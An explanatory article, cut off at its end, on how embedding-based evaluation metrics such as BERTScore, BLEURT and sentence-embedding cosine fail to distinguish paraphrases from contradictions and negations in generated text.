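# How embedding-based similarity metrics miss inferential meaning in generated text

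## What the metrics compute and what inferential meaning is

Automatic evaluation metrics are formulas or trained models that score the quality of computer-generated text, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's reply. Most compare the generated text (the candidate) with a text that a person wrote for the same input (the reference). Human ratings remain the gold standard, as Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao note in *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), but they are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers use automatic scores for day-to-day work. Embedding-based metrics turn words or whole sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) and give a high score to a candidate whose vectors lie close to the reference's. A review by Oliva, Correia and colleagues, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (2025), places them between older metrics that count shared words and newer ones that prompt a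 large language model to act as judge. The review also warns that embeddings may represent sentences with opposite meanings as similar.

If the reference is "Emerging economies will remain weak," the candidate "Emerging markets will remain weak" is a fair paraphrase that changes one word. The candidate "Emerging economies won't remain weak" also changes one word, but it contradicts the reference. This is a minimal-edit error, in which the candidate repeats the reference except for a small change that alters the meaning.

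In *MENLI*, the source of this example, Chen and Eger (2022) built thousands of such triples and checked which candidate each metric scored higher. Across nine kinds of meaning error, the word-counting metric BLEU scored the paraphrase higher in an average of only 27% of cases. BERTScore, the best-known embedding-based metric, did so in 61%, where chance would give 50%. BLEURT, which learns from human ratings, did so in 80%. The test is hard by design, since the paraphrases share as few words with the reference as possible and the corrupted copies share as many as possible, but a metric that measured meaning ought to pass it.

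### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

The inferential meaning of a sentence is what it lets a reader conclude, together with what it rules out. Linguists and computer scientists pin this down with the notion of entailment. In the strict sense, A entails B if B must be true whenever A is. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, give the looser working version: a text T entails a hypothesis H if a person who reads and trusts T would infer that H is most likely true. They also give a logical form,

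$$(\phi_T \land B) \models \phi_H$$

where $\phi_T$ and $\phi_H$ are logical formulas for the two texts and $B$ is the background knowledge that speakers share. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails that the Mona Lisa is his work, provided $B$ includes the rule that whatever someone paints is that person's work. The reverse fails, because a work can also be a symphony.

Two texts are equivalent when each entails the other. Another of Chen and Eger's test items shows why both directions matter. In the reference, bilateral trade is more than 100 billion dollars a year; in the corrupted candidate, it is more than 814 billion. Read literally, the candidate entails the reference, since anything above 814 billion is also above 100 billion. But the reference doesn't entail the candidate, because trade above 100 billion need not be above 814 billion. A check that ran only from candidate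 to reference would miss this error.

A contradicts B when they cannot both be true, and the pair is neutral when A neither entails nor contradicts B. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) turned these labels into a task that ordinary people could do. They showed crowd workers a photo caption without the photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples of animals outdoors (entailment), puppies running to catch a stick (neutral) and pets sitting on a couch (contradiction).

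Judging contradiction also requires assuming that both sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat and the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues mostly settled this by tying both sentences to the same scene. In scoring translations or summaries, the assumption needs little justification because the reference and candidate both render the same source.

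Annotators sometimes disagree about inference labels. Bowman and colleagues collected four extra judgments for each of about 57,000 sentence pairs. All five annotators agreed on 58% of the pairs, and at least three agreed on 98%. Agreement was highest for contradiction, the relation that matters most here, and lowest for neutral.

A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier trained on such data. Given an ordered pair of texts, it outputs three probabilities that sum to 1: $e$ for entailment, $c$ for contradiction and $n$ for neutral. Chen and Eger build a translation metric from an NLI model by averaging $e$ from reference to candidate and $e$ from candidate to reference. When a metric compares a summary with its source document, it should check only whether the document entails the summary, because a summary leaves things out on purpose.

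### Counting shared words

None of the embedding-based metrics set out to detect contradictions. They answered a different complaint, about BLEU (the usual metric for translation) and ROUGE (the usual one for summaries). Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues explain in *BERTScore* (2019), such metrics build on two shares, precision ($P_n$) and recall ($R_n$):

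$$P_n = \frac{\text{candidate n-grams also found in the reference}}{\text{all candidate n-grams}}, \qquad R_n = \frac{\text{reference n-grams also found in the candidate}}{\text{all reference n-grams}}$$

BLEU is based on n-gram precision. It lets each reference n-gram match only once, combines the precisions for several values of n (typically 1 to 4) using a geometric mean, and penalises very short candidates. ROUGE-n measures n-gram recall.

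These counts can't distinguish the candidates in the opening example, because each one shares four of its five words and two of its four word pairs with the reference.

Zhang and colleagues were concerned with a different failure, in which metrics underrate a generator that expresses the right content in different words from the reference. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and word stems, ranks the two sentences the same way.

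Liu, Lowe and colleagues, in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), describe an extreme case from conversation. Someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down, the model's reply accepts it and mentions a film about Turing, and BLEU gives the model 0 for a perfectly sensible answer. (An entailment test against that reference would fail the reply as well. In open conversation a candidate can disagree with the reference and still be good, so the comparison with a reference means much less there than it does in translation.)

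### Static word embeddings and three ways to score a sentence

The remedy was to compare words by meaning, or by something close to it. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced *word2vec*, which gives each word one vector, learned by training a simple model to predict words. The continuous bag-of-words variant averages the vectors of the neighbouring words, four on each side in the best setting, and predicts the word in the middle. The other variant, skip-gram, takes one word and predicts those around it, with less weight on the distant ones.

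GloVe, from Stanford, instead starts by counting how often each pair of words occurs together across a whole corpus. It then fits vectors whose dot products match the logarithm of the probability of co-occurrence.

Both methods yield static word embeddings: a word has the same vector in every sentence. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

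$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together, even if they are opposites. In GloVe, the words near "frog" include "toad" and the names of several frog genera. According to the Stanford NLP page for GloVe, "man" and "woman" are similar because both describe human beings, yet people often consider them opposites, and a single number cannot express both facts.

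Liu and colleagues describe three common ways to turn word vectors into a single score for a sentence. Here, $x$ is the reference, $\hat{x}$ is the candidate, $|x|$ is the number of words in $x$, and $e_w$ is the vector of word $w$.

The *embedding average* takes the mean of the word vectors in each text and compares the two means:

$$\bar{e}_x = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{w \in x} e_w, \qquad \text{EA}(x, \hat{x}) = \cos(\bar{e}_x, \bar{e}_{\hat{x}})$$

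*Greedy matching* never builds a sentence vector. It pairs each word with the most similar word on the other side, averages those similarities, and repeats the procedure in the opposite direction:

$$G(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{w \in x} \max_{\hat{w} \in \hat{x}} \cos(e_w, e_{\hat{w}}), \qquad \text{GM}(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{G(x, \hat{x}) + G(\hat{x}, x)}{2}$$

*Vector extrema* builds a sentence vector by keeping, in each dimension $d$, the most extreme value that any word in the sentence has there:

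$$e_{xd} = \begin{cases} \max_{w \in x} e_{wd} & \text{if } \max_{w \in x} e_{wd} > |\min_{w \in x} e_{wd}| \\ \min_{w \in x} e_{wd} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If three words have the values 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4 in some dimension, the sentence vector gets −0.7, the value farthest from zero. The idea is that common words have vectors near the origin because they appear in many different contexts, so the extreme values come mostly from informative words. The metric then computes the cosine similarity between the two sentence vectors.

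All three formulas ignore word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so they have the same word vectors and therefore the same mean, best matches and extremes. The pair scores exactly 1 on all three metrics, however good the embeddings are.

### BERTScore

BERTScore keeps greedy matching but takes its vectors from BERT, a neural network trained to predict hidden words in large amounts of raw text. BERT produces contextual embeddings, in which the vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, so the vectors for "man" as biter and "man" as bitten can now differ. Zhang and colleagues compute the score as follows.

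1. Split the reference into tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and the candidate into $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_l$. Run each sentence through the model to get one vector per token, and scale every vector to length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors is just their inner product.
2. For each reference token, find the most similar candidate token. The average of these best similarities is the recall.
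3. Do the same from the candidate's side. That average is the precision.
4. Combine the two by their harmonic mean, F1.

In symbols, with $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between the vectors of reference token $x_i$ and candidate token $\hat{x}_j$:

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{1 \le j \le l} s_{ij}, \qquad P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{j=1}^{l} \max_{1 \le i \le k} s_{ij}$$

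$$F_{\text{BERT}} = 2 \, \frac{P_{\text{BERT}} \cdot R_{\text{BERT}}}{P_{\text{BERT}} + R_{\text{BERT}}}$$

Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for general use, and for English a larger relative of BERT called RoBERTa.

In the opening example, if the four repeated words match their own copies at 0.98 and the odd word out matches its replacement at 0.85 (invented numbers), the score is about 0.95. It is the same whether the odd pair is "economies" and "markets" or "will" and "won't", because the formula has no term that distinguishes a harmless substitution from one that reverses the meaning. With real embeddings, which candidate scores higher depends on small differences in how close the model places the words in each pair and how far each substitution shifts the vectors of the other words.

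Two refinements are optional. The first gives rare words more weight. If a test set has $M$ reference sentences and $M_w$ of them contain the token $w$, the inverse document frequency of $w$ is

$$\text{idf}(w) = \log \frac{M}{M_w}$$

and the weighted recall is

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{idf}(x_i) \, \max_{1 \le j \le l} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{idf}(x_i)}$$

with precision treated likewise. For meaning errors this cuts both ways. An unusual name counts for more, while "not", being common, counts for less. On translations Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes didn't, and they left it off for most of their other experiments.

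The other refinement is cosmetic. Raw scores crowd into a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues paired up random sentences, a million pairs for each language and model, took the average score $b$ of these unrelated pairs as a floor, and rescaled:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{R_{\text{BERT}} - b}{1 - b}$$

If $b$ were 0.80, a raw 0.95 would become 0.75. The ranking of candidates stays exactly as it was.

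Zhang and colleagues write that the goal of comparing a candidate with a reference is to evaluate "semantic equivalence". By the definition above, that means entailment in both directions, which BERTScore's formulas do not test for. The metric is still used to score the output of large language models. For example, *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) reports BERTScore precision, recall and F1 for generated text.

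### BLEURT

BLEURT is a different kind of object, and calling it a similarity metric is a bit loose. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, start from BERT too, but they feed it the reference and the candidate together, so that the network can compare the two texts internally. BERT produces, besides its vectors for the words, one summary vector for the whole input, $\tilde{v}_{\text{[CLS]}}$. A single linear layer turns it into a predicted human rating,

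$$\hat{y} = W \tilde{v}_{\text{[CLS]}} + b$$

and training adjusts $W$, $b$ and BERT itself to minimise the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the ratings that people actually gave. There is no cosine anywhere. If the raters punished contradictions, and the training data held enough of them, BLEURT could in principle learn to punish them too.

Human ratings are scarce, though: about 5,000 translations for the earliest of the yearly contests Sellam and colleagues used. So they added a stage of training in between. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions, by masking words and letting BERT fill the gaps, by translating a sentence into another language and back, and by deleting words at random. The model then learned to predict several signals for each pair of original and altered text:

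- the BLEU score;
- ROUGE precision, recall and F-score;
- BERTScore precision, recall and F-score;
- how probable each text is as a back-translation of the other, through French and through German;
- the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral, from a BERT model trained on an NLI dataset;
- whether the altered version came from back-translation or from mask-filling.

Sellam and colleagues trained some versions of the metric with one signal alone and others with all signals but one. Entailment improved agreement with human ratings, as did BERTScore and the back-translation probabilities, while BLEU and ROUGE reduced it.

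But the entailment signal shapes BLEURT only during this intermediate stage. The finished metric outputs one number, a predicted human rating, and no separate probability of contradiction. The alterations were also random, so contradictory pairs arose only by chance, such as when a deletion removed the word "not". In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), Anschütz, Lozano and Groh illustrate the problem with a single example, a sentence that both rephrases and negates its reference but still gets 0.67 from BLEURT-20, a later version whose scores run roughly from 0 to 1.

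*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) measures generated text with BLEU and BLEURT, and separately uses a large language model to check whether generated conclusions contradict their premises.

### Cosine between sentence embeddings

Evaluation software now commonly offers a simpler metric than either, the cosine between one vector for the whole reference and one for the whole candidate. The vectors come from an encoder built for the purpose. Most of these encoders are modeled on the one Reimers and Gurevych presented in *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which they designed for speed. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences with ordinary BERT means running the network on every pair, nearly 50 million times, which took about 65 hours. Storing one vector per sentence reduced the time to about five seconds.

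Sentence-BERT averages BERT's output vectors over the sentence. Without further training that works badly, worse than averaging GloVe vectors, so Reimers and Gurevych trained the encoder on about a million NLI pairs. From the two sentence vectors $u$ and $v$, a classifier had to predict entailment, contradiction or neutral:

$$o = \text{softmax}(W_t(u, v, |u - v|))$$

So the encoder that produces these vectors was trained on human labels for inference. But when it is used to measure similarity, the classifier is removed and only $\cos(u, v)$ remains. Reimers and Gurevych then showed its strength mainly on tests where people had rated how related two sentences are, from 0 to 5. Relatedness is a weaker requirement than equivalence. For example, a sentence and its denial are closely related.

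### Terms for judging a metric

Researchers usually validate a metric by its correlation with human ratings. Segment-level correlation compares the scores for individual sentences or texts. System-level correlation averages each program's scores first and then compares the averages. This is an easier test and less sensitive to rare errors, because a translation program that drops a "not" once in two hundred sentences will barely change its average.

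AUROC is the usual measure of how well a score separates two kinds of pairs, such as paraphrases and non-paraphrases. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive pair above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and a value below that means the score tends to rank negative pairs above positive ones.

A metric can also serve as a reward, the number that a text generator is trained to increase. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that BERTScore suits this use because it is differentiable, meaning that a training procedure can work out which small changes to the generator would raise the score. Training on such a reward can then push the generator towards any contradiction that scores well.

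## Why closeness in an embedding space is not entailment

Static word embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Training applies this idea in reverse by giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, whether or not their meanings are similar. Opposites can easily get similar vectors this way, because the words around "expensive" and "inexpensive" in descriptions of hotels, or around "east" and "west" in descriptions of roads, are much the same.

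Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, listed the nearest neighbours of a few words in GloVe, before and after a correction that they call counter-fitting:

| Word | Nearest words in GloVe | Nearest words after counter-fitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
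| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Two of the five words nearest to "expensive" mean the opposite. The problem is subtler with "British". Its neighbour "American" isn't its opposite, but swapping one for the other in a news report will usually make the report false.

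### Adding opposites and direction from dictionaries

Mrkšić and colleagues wanted vectors for a restaurant-finding dialogue system, which is of little use if it treats "cheaper" as a rewording of "expensive". Counter-fitting takes finished vectors and moves them to fit a list $S$ of 31,828 synonym pairs and a list $A$ of 12,802 antonym pairs. The pairs come from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database, and from a large database of paraphrases. Let $v_i$ be the old vector of word $i$, $v'_i$ the new one, $d(u, v) = 1 - \cos(u, v)$ the distance between two vectors, and $\tau(x) = \max(0, x)$. The method minimises the sum of three penalties:

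$$\text{AR} = \sum_{(i,j) \in A} \tau\big(1 - d(v'_i, v'_j)\big), \qquad \text{SA} = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} \tau\big(d(v'_i, v'_j)\big)$$

$$\text{VSP} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \tau\big(d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\big)$$

AR ("antonym repel") pushes the vectors of antonyms apart until they are at right angles. SA ("synonym attract") pulls the vectors of synonyms towards the same direction. VSP ("vector space preservation") penalises any word that moves away from its original close neighbours $N(i)$.

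Mrkšić and colleagues tested counter-fitting on SimLex-999, 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning, with instructions to ignore mere association. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation between GloVe's cosines and the human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet's antonyms alone raised it to 0.52, and the synonyms alone only to 0.46. For vectors that already incorporated paraphrase data, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.74. WordNet's antonyms accounted for that entire gain, so learning from paraphrases had not supplied the missing information about opposites. Counter-fitting put "sunset" and "sunrise" at about the right distance but left "bride" and "groom" too close.

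A successor, Attract-Repel, takes the rest of the vocabulary into account. Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, process the word pairs in small batches. Synonyms must end up closer to each other, by a fixed margin, than either is to its nearest other word in the batch. Antonyms must end up at least as far apart as either is from its most distant other word. A further penalty ties every vector to its starting position. English GloVe vectors went from 0.32 to 0.65 on SimLex-999, where counter-fitting with the same word lists reached 0.50. (GloVe starts lower than in the earlier experiment because this one used a fresh set of human ratings.)

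In a control experiment, vectors that started out random scored 0.01 on SimLex-999 before the procedure and 0.54 after it. Word lists alone therefore produced a better score than GloVe vectors trained only on text, although SimLex-999 rewards exactly the kind of knowledge such lists contain.

Direction is missing too. Every terrier is a dog, but not every dog is a terrier, and cosine similarity gives the same number whichever word comes first. LEAR, from Vulić and Mrkšić (2017), in *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment*, extends Attract-Repel with 1.5 million pairs from WordNet in which the first word is a kind of the second. It keeps such words at a small angle and stores their order in the length of the vectors, $|x|$. After training, "terrier" has length 0.87, "dog" 2.64, "mammal" 8.57, "animal" 11.91 and "organism" 20.08. The best version scores a pair by adding the cosine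 distance to

$$D(x, y) = \frac{|x| - |y|}{|x| + |y|}$$

which is negative when $x$ is the more specific word.

LEAR picked the more general word of a pair 96% of the time, against 44% for ordinary word2vec vectors. On the harder task of deciding whether one word entails the other and in which direction, the figures were 88% and 34%. Vulić and Mrkšić also used graded human judgements, in which "a guest is a type of person" scores 4.33 out of 6 and "a person is a type of guest" scores 1.73. LEAR's correlation with these judgements was 0.686, against a previous best of 0.540.

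Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a metric that compared LEAR's vectors by cosine would lose the direction of entailment that their lengths encode. A hierarchy of words also doesn't determine what sentences entail. "A dog barked" entails "an animal barked", but "no" reverses the entailment, so "no animal barked" entails "no dog barked".

### One changed word in ten

Turning word similarities into a sentence score adds a problem of its own. Take a ten-word reference and a candidate that repeats nine of the words and replaces the tenth with its opposite. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1, that unrelated words are at right angles (cosine 0), and that the two opposites, $a$ and $b$, have cosine 0.6. With $w_1, \dots, w_9$ for the shared words, the embedding average gives

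$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i + a\right) \cdot \left(\sum_i w_i + b\right)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = \frac{9 + 0.6}{10} = 0.96$$

Each shared word contributes 1 to the top of the fraction, the opposites contribute 0.6, and every other product is 0.

A paraphrase that keeps five words and replaces the other five with synonyms, each at cosine 0.7, scores

$$\frac{5 + 5 \times 0.7}{10} = 0.85$$

The contradiction wins, even though the word vectors correctly place every synonym pair closer together than the opposites.

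Greedy matching gives the same figures. Nine words find their own copies at 1 and the tenth finds its opposite at 0.6, which averages 0.96 in both directions, and the paraphrase again averages 0.85. BERTScore's F1 would come out the same if its vectors didn't change with context. In general, replacing $k$ of $n$ words at cosine $c$ gives

$$1 - \frac{k(1 - c)}{n}$$

The score depends only on how many words change and how far their embeddings move. Each change affects the score less in a longer sentence. In a forty-word sentence, the same swap of opposites lowers the score by 0.01.

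Better word vectors offer limited help. Even if counter-fitting made the opposites orthogonal, with a cosine of 0, the contradiction would still score 0.90, higher than the paraphrase. The paraphrase would score higher only if the synonyms also moved closer, to a cosine above 0.8. A sufficiently negative cosine between the opposites would help the embedding average, but it would not change the greedy-matching score, because each opposite would instead match an unrelated word with a cosine of 0.

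Inserting a "not" changes the scores just as little. If its vector is at right angles to the other ten, the embedding-average score is $\sqrt{10/11}$, or about 0.95. Under greedy matching, recall is 1 because every word of the reference still has a copy in the generated sentence.

Real encoders don't satisfy these assumptions, but they can also place a negated sentence closer to the original than a lightly reworded one. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, an encoder that produces one vector per sentence. The original is a 44-word sentence about funding that "may be available" for former Fulbright scholars. A version with "may very well be available" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while a negated version had 0.98. This is only one sentence, and an encoder like SONAR does more than average independent word vectors.

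In contextual embeddings, changing one word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours, so the repeated words no longer match exactly. In the ten-word example, the nine repeated words would have to fall to an average cosine of about 0.88 before the contradiction's score dropped to the paraphrase's 0.85. This is possible, but only if the model has learned to treat the change as a large one.

### Two formal mismatches

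Formal semantics represents the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, write this set as $[\![x]\!]$ and define entailment as inclusion:

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff [\![x]\!] \subseteq [\![y]\!]$$

Suppose John has zero, one, two or three cats. "John has at least two cats" is true in two of these four situations, and "John has at least one cat" is true in those two and one more. The first sentence therefore entails the second, but not the reverse. Cosine similarity is symmetric, with $\cos(u, v) = \cos(v, u)$ for any two embeddings $u$ and $v$, so no cutoff on it can coincide with entailment.

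The symmetry of a similarity score matters less than it seems when comparing a candidate with a reference, because the ideal relation between them is equivalence, which is symmetric, as is contradiction. But a symmetric score can't distinguish an omission from an addition. If the reference is "the minister resigned on Tuesday" and the candidate is "the minister resigned", the candidate omits a detail. If the texts are swapped, the candidate adds a detail that the reference doesn't support, which is often worse, but the score stays the same. BERTScore's precision and recall do differ in this example, but swapping the texts only swaps their values, so the recommended F1 is the same in both cases.

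Equivalence is also transitive (if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C), but having a cosine above a threshold is not. If five vectors lie in a plane, each 25 degrees from the next, then neighboring vectors have a cosine of 0.91 and would count as paraphrases under a threshold of 0.9. But the first and last vectors are 100 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.17.

This argument also has a gap, because it shows only that some arrangements of vectors break transitivity, and an encoder doesn't have to use them. An encoder that gave all equivalent sentences the same vector, and put every other sentence well away from it, would satisfy both conditions. The embedding space has plenty of room for this. The vectors of contradictory sentences can all be nearly at right angles to one another, as those of unrelated sentences should be, and a metric should give low scores to both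 kinds of pair. Contradictory sentences can't all point in opposite directions, since "the car is red", "the car is blue" and "the car is green" exclude one another, and three vectors can't all have pairwise cosines below −0.5.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger impossibility result for CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one space and matches them by cosine similarity. The paper sets three conditions for negation. First, the caption "not x" should be closer to pictures of other things than to pictures of x. Second, it should be closer to those other pictures than the caption "x" is. Third, two negated captions should be more similar to each other than the two plain captions are. The first condition is best met by making "not x" the exact opposite of "x". But reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the third condition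 fails, and "not chair" ends up closer to "penguin" than to "not penguin". The result depends on the third condition, which a metric for generated text doesn't need, because it only has to place a denial far from what it denies.

### What encoders learn to call similar

If an embedding space has room to place contradictory sentences far apart, part of the failure must come from training, and retraining can separate them. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) retrained a widely used sentence encoder based on MPNet, a relative of BERT. Before retraining, the encoder gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". GPT-3.5 wrote four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences, and training moved each original towards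 its hedged versions ("probably", "reportedly") and away from its negated ones. Afterwards, the "hoax" sentence scored 0.39 and the "no doubt" sentence scored 0.85.

The change carried over to other material. One benchmark pairs two queries that differ by a negation with two documents, and counts a success only if the encoder ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The original encoder succeeded 8% of the time, and the retrained one 41%. The average score over 56 general-purpose datasets fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1, but the score for ordinary document retrieval fell more, from 43.1 to 35.8.

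Ordinary training does little to make an encoder separate a sentence from its denial. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) quotes a common graded definition of similarity. Texts get 0.2 if they share a topic, 0.4 if they share some details, 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, and 0.8 if only unimportant details differ. The scale has no entry for contradiction. A sentence and its denial share a topic and nearly all their details, so an annotator could reasonably give them 0.4 or 0.6, and an encoder that learned to reproduce such scores would be working as intended.

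### Whether text alone contains entailment

One could take the antonym results to mean that entailment can't come from text statistics at all. Merrill and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, it can. Their simplest case is a speaker who picks at random among the sentences they believe to be true. If $x$ entails $y$, everyone who says $x$ also believes $y$, and after $x$ they are as likely to say $y$ as to say $x$ again. If $x$ doesn't entail $y$, some people who say $x$ don't believe $y$, and $y$ follows less often. So, with $p(xy)$ for the probability of a text that begins with $x$ and then $y$,

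$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy) = p(xx)$$

Real speakers try to be informative and brief. For speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the cost of producing it, the condition becomes

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the text stops there. The left side measures how likely $y$ is after $x$, relative to stopping, and the right side does the same for $y$ after $y$ itself. They match when saying $y$ after $x$ is as pointless as repeating it.

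Detecting entailment by counting how often sentences follow one another would take an impractical amount of text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that this would require about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, for entailments between four-word sentences, and $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but they doubted that models at the time did this well enough, partly because the formula uses $p(yy)$, the probability of the sentence $y$ occurring twice in a row, and people rarely repeat themselves this way.

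The follow-up, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), tested the formula on real language models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The formula separated entailment from non-entailment better than chance on four broad datasets, and better language models did better. But entailed sentences were more likely continuations, whereas the theory had predicted they would be less likely. People seem to repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In samples from six kinds of text, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five before them, compared with the few in 100,000 that the theory would allow. Many of these sentences restated a point for emphasis or drew a conclusion.

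Merrill and colleagues report that, according to an erratum to the original proof, the formula can also flag nearly contradictory sentence pairs as entailments.

So text carries information about entailment, and language models pick up some of it, but this doesn't show that cosine similarity measures entailment. The formula uses the probability of one whole sentence following another, which depends on their order. Embedding-based metrics instead compare vectors, and two words or sentences can have similar vectors because they fit the same contexts, even if no sensible speaker would assert both.

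### Present in the vectors, lost in the cosine

A vector can also encode information that has little effect on its cosines. Two vectors of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, that differ in only one position have a cosine of 0.98. If that position records whether the sentence is negated, a classifier that uses it alone can separate affirmative from negated sentences perfectly. Sentence-BERT's original training used a roughly similar classifier, whose inputs included the differences between the two vectors, so the model could learn to detect contradictions without lowering the cosine between contradictory sentences.

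The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from image search. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to rank everyday photographs by their cosine similarity to a short text. When the text named an object, such as "a dog", photographs containing the object outscored those without it 88% of the time. Negating the text, as in "no dog", hardly changed the ranking. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.94, and photographs without the object scored higher in only 11% of comparisons.

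Yet the text vectors did encode the negation. The difference between the vectors for "not X" and "X" pointed in a similar direction across objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. When Alshehri and colleagues ranked photographs along that direction alone, those without the object ranked higher 70% of the time. They also split each text vector into a part that the plain object vectors could account for and a remainder. Amplifying the remainder raised accuracy for "not A" from 12% to 66%.

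The same method failed for "neither A nor B", because the remainder favoured photographs that contained the objects. CLIP's text vectors therefore capture only part of the logic of negation. Scoring the photograph for "X", converting the score to a probability $p$, and using $1 - p$ worked much better and was right 89% of the time. This approach handles negation entirely outside the vectors and needs a separate step to identify what the text negates.

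Retraining helped little on the "no X" test, where five versions of CLIP that other groups had fine-tuned, mostly to handle negation, scored between 9% and 19%. This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Truong and colleagues got from a text encoder, unless the difference is due to the task. The embedding of "no dog" has to be close to every photograph without a dog, while the embedding of a negated sentence only has to move away from that of the original. If the task does explain the difference, the text result is the better guide to metrics that compare two texts.

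Work on audio suggests a weaker encoding of negation. In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) studied models that match recordings with descriptions. Switching a sound from present to absent moved the text vector only 30% as far as replacing it with another sound, and they conclude that the models under-encode negation. But they measured this with similarity scores, which would miss a small shift in a consistent direction. Subtracting a fraction of the unwanted sound's vector raised one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 43.5% to 54.5%, though retrieval from a full collection improved by only a point or two on average.

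Cosine similarity can miss other information in vectors besides negation. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports this for personas in the internal vectors of three language models. Simple linear classifiers recovered the personas much better than a search for the nearest vectors by cosine. Restricting the vectors to ten directions chosen with the help of labels raised the AUROC of the cosine search by 0.10 to 0.14. Choosing directions by how much the vectors varied along them didn't give this gain, so the improvement depended on the labels.

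### Which arguments reach BLEURT

Most of these objections don't apply to BLEURT. It processes both texts together and computes no cosine, so the dilution arithmetic doesn't apply, and a single difference, such as "will" against "won't", can dominate the score. The symmetry argument doesn't apply either, because swapping the texts changes the input and can change the output. BLEURT doesn't guarantee transitivity, but almost no trained score with a cutoff does.

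BLEURT also avoids the information loss of cosine similarity, because its final layer learns which directions in its summary vector matter. But it still depends on human ratings. If raters treat a dropped "not" as a small slip in an otherwise fluent sentence, BLEURT will learn to penalize it only slightly.

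## Which changes of meaning the scores miss in perturbation tests

A perturbation test measures how much an error changes a text's score. Researchers take a good text, insert one known error, and score the text again against the same reference. Nothing else has changed, so any difference in the score comes from the error.

Whether a metric passes depends on how large a difference the test requires. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, required very little. They took two sets of human-written texts for the same inputs and scored one set against the other to get a base score. Then they damaged the first set and scored it again. A metric passed if the damaged set's average was worse than the base score. Where the amount of damage could vary, the average also had to keep falling as the damage grew.

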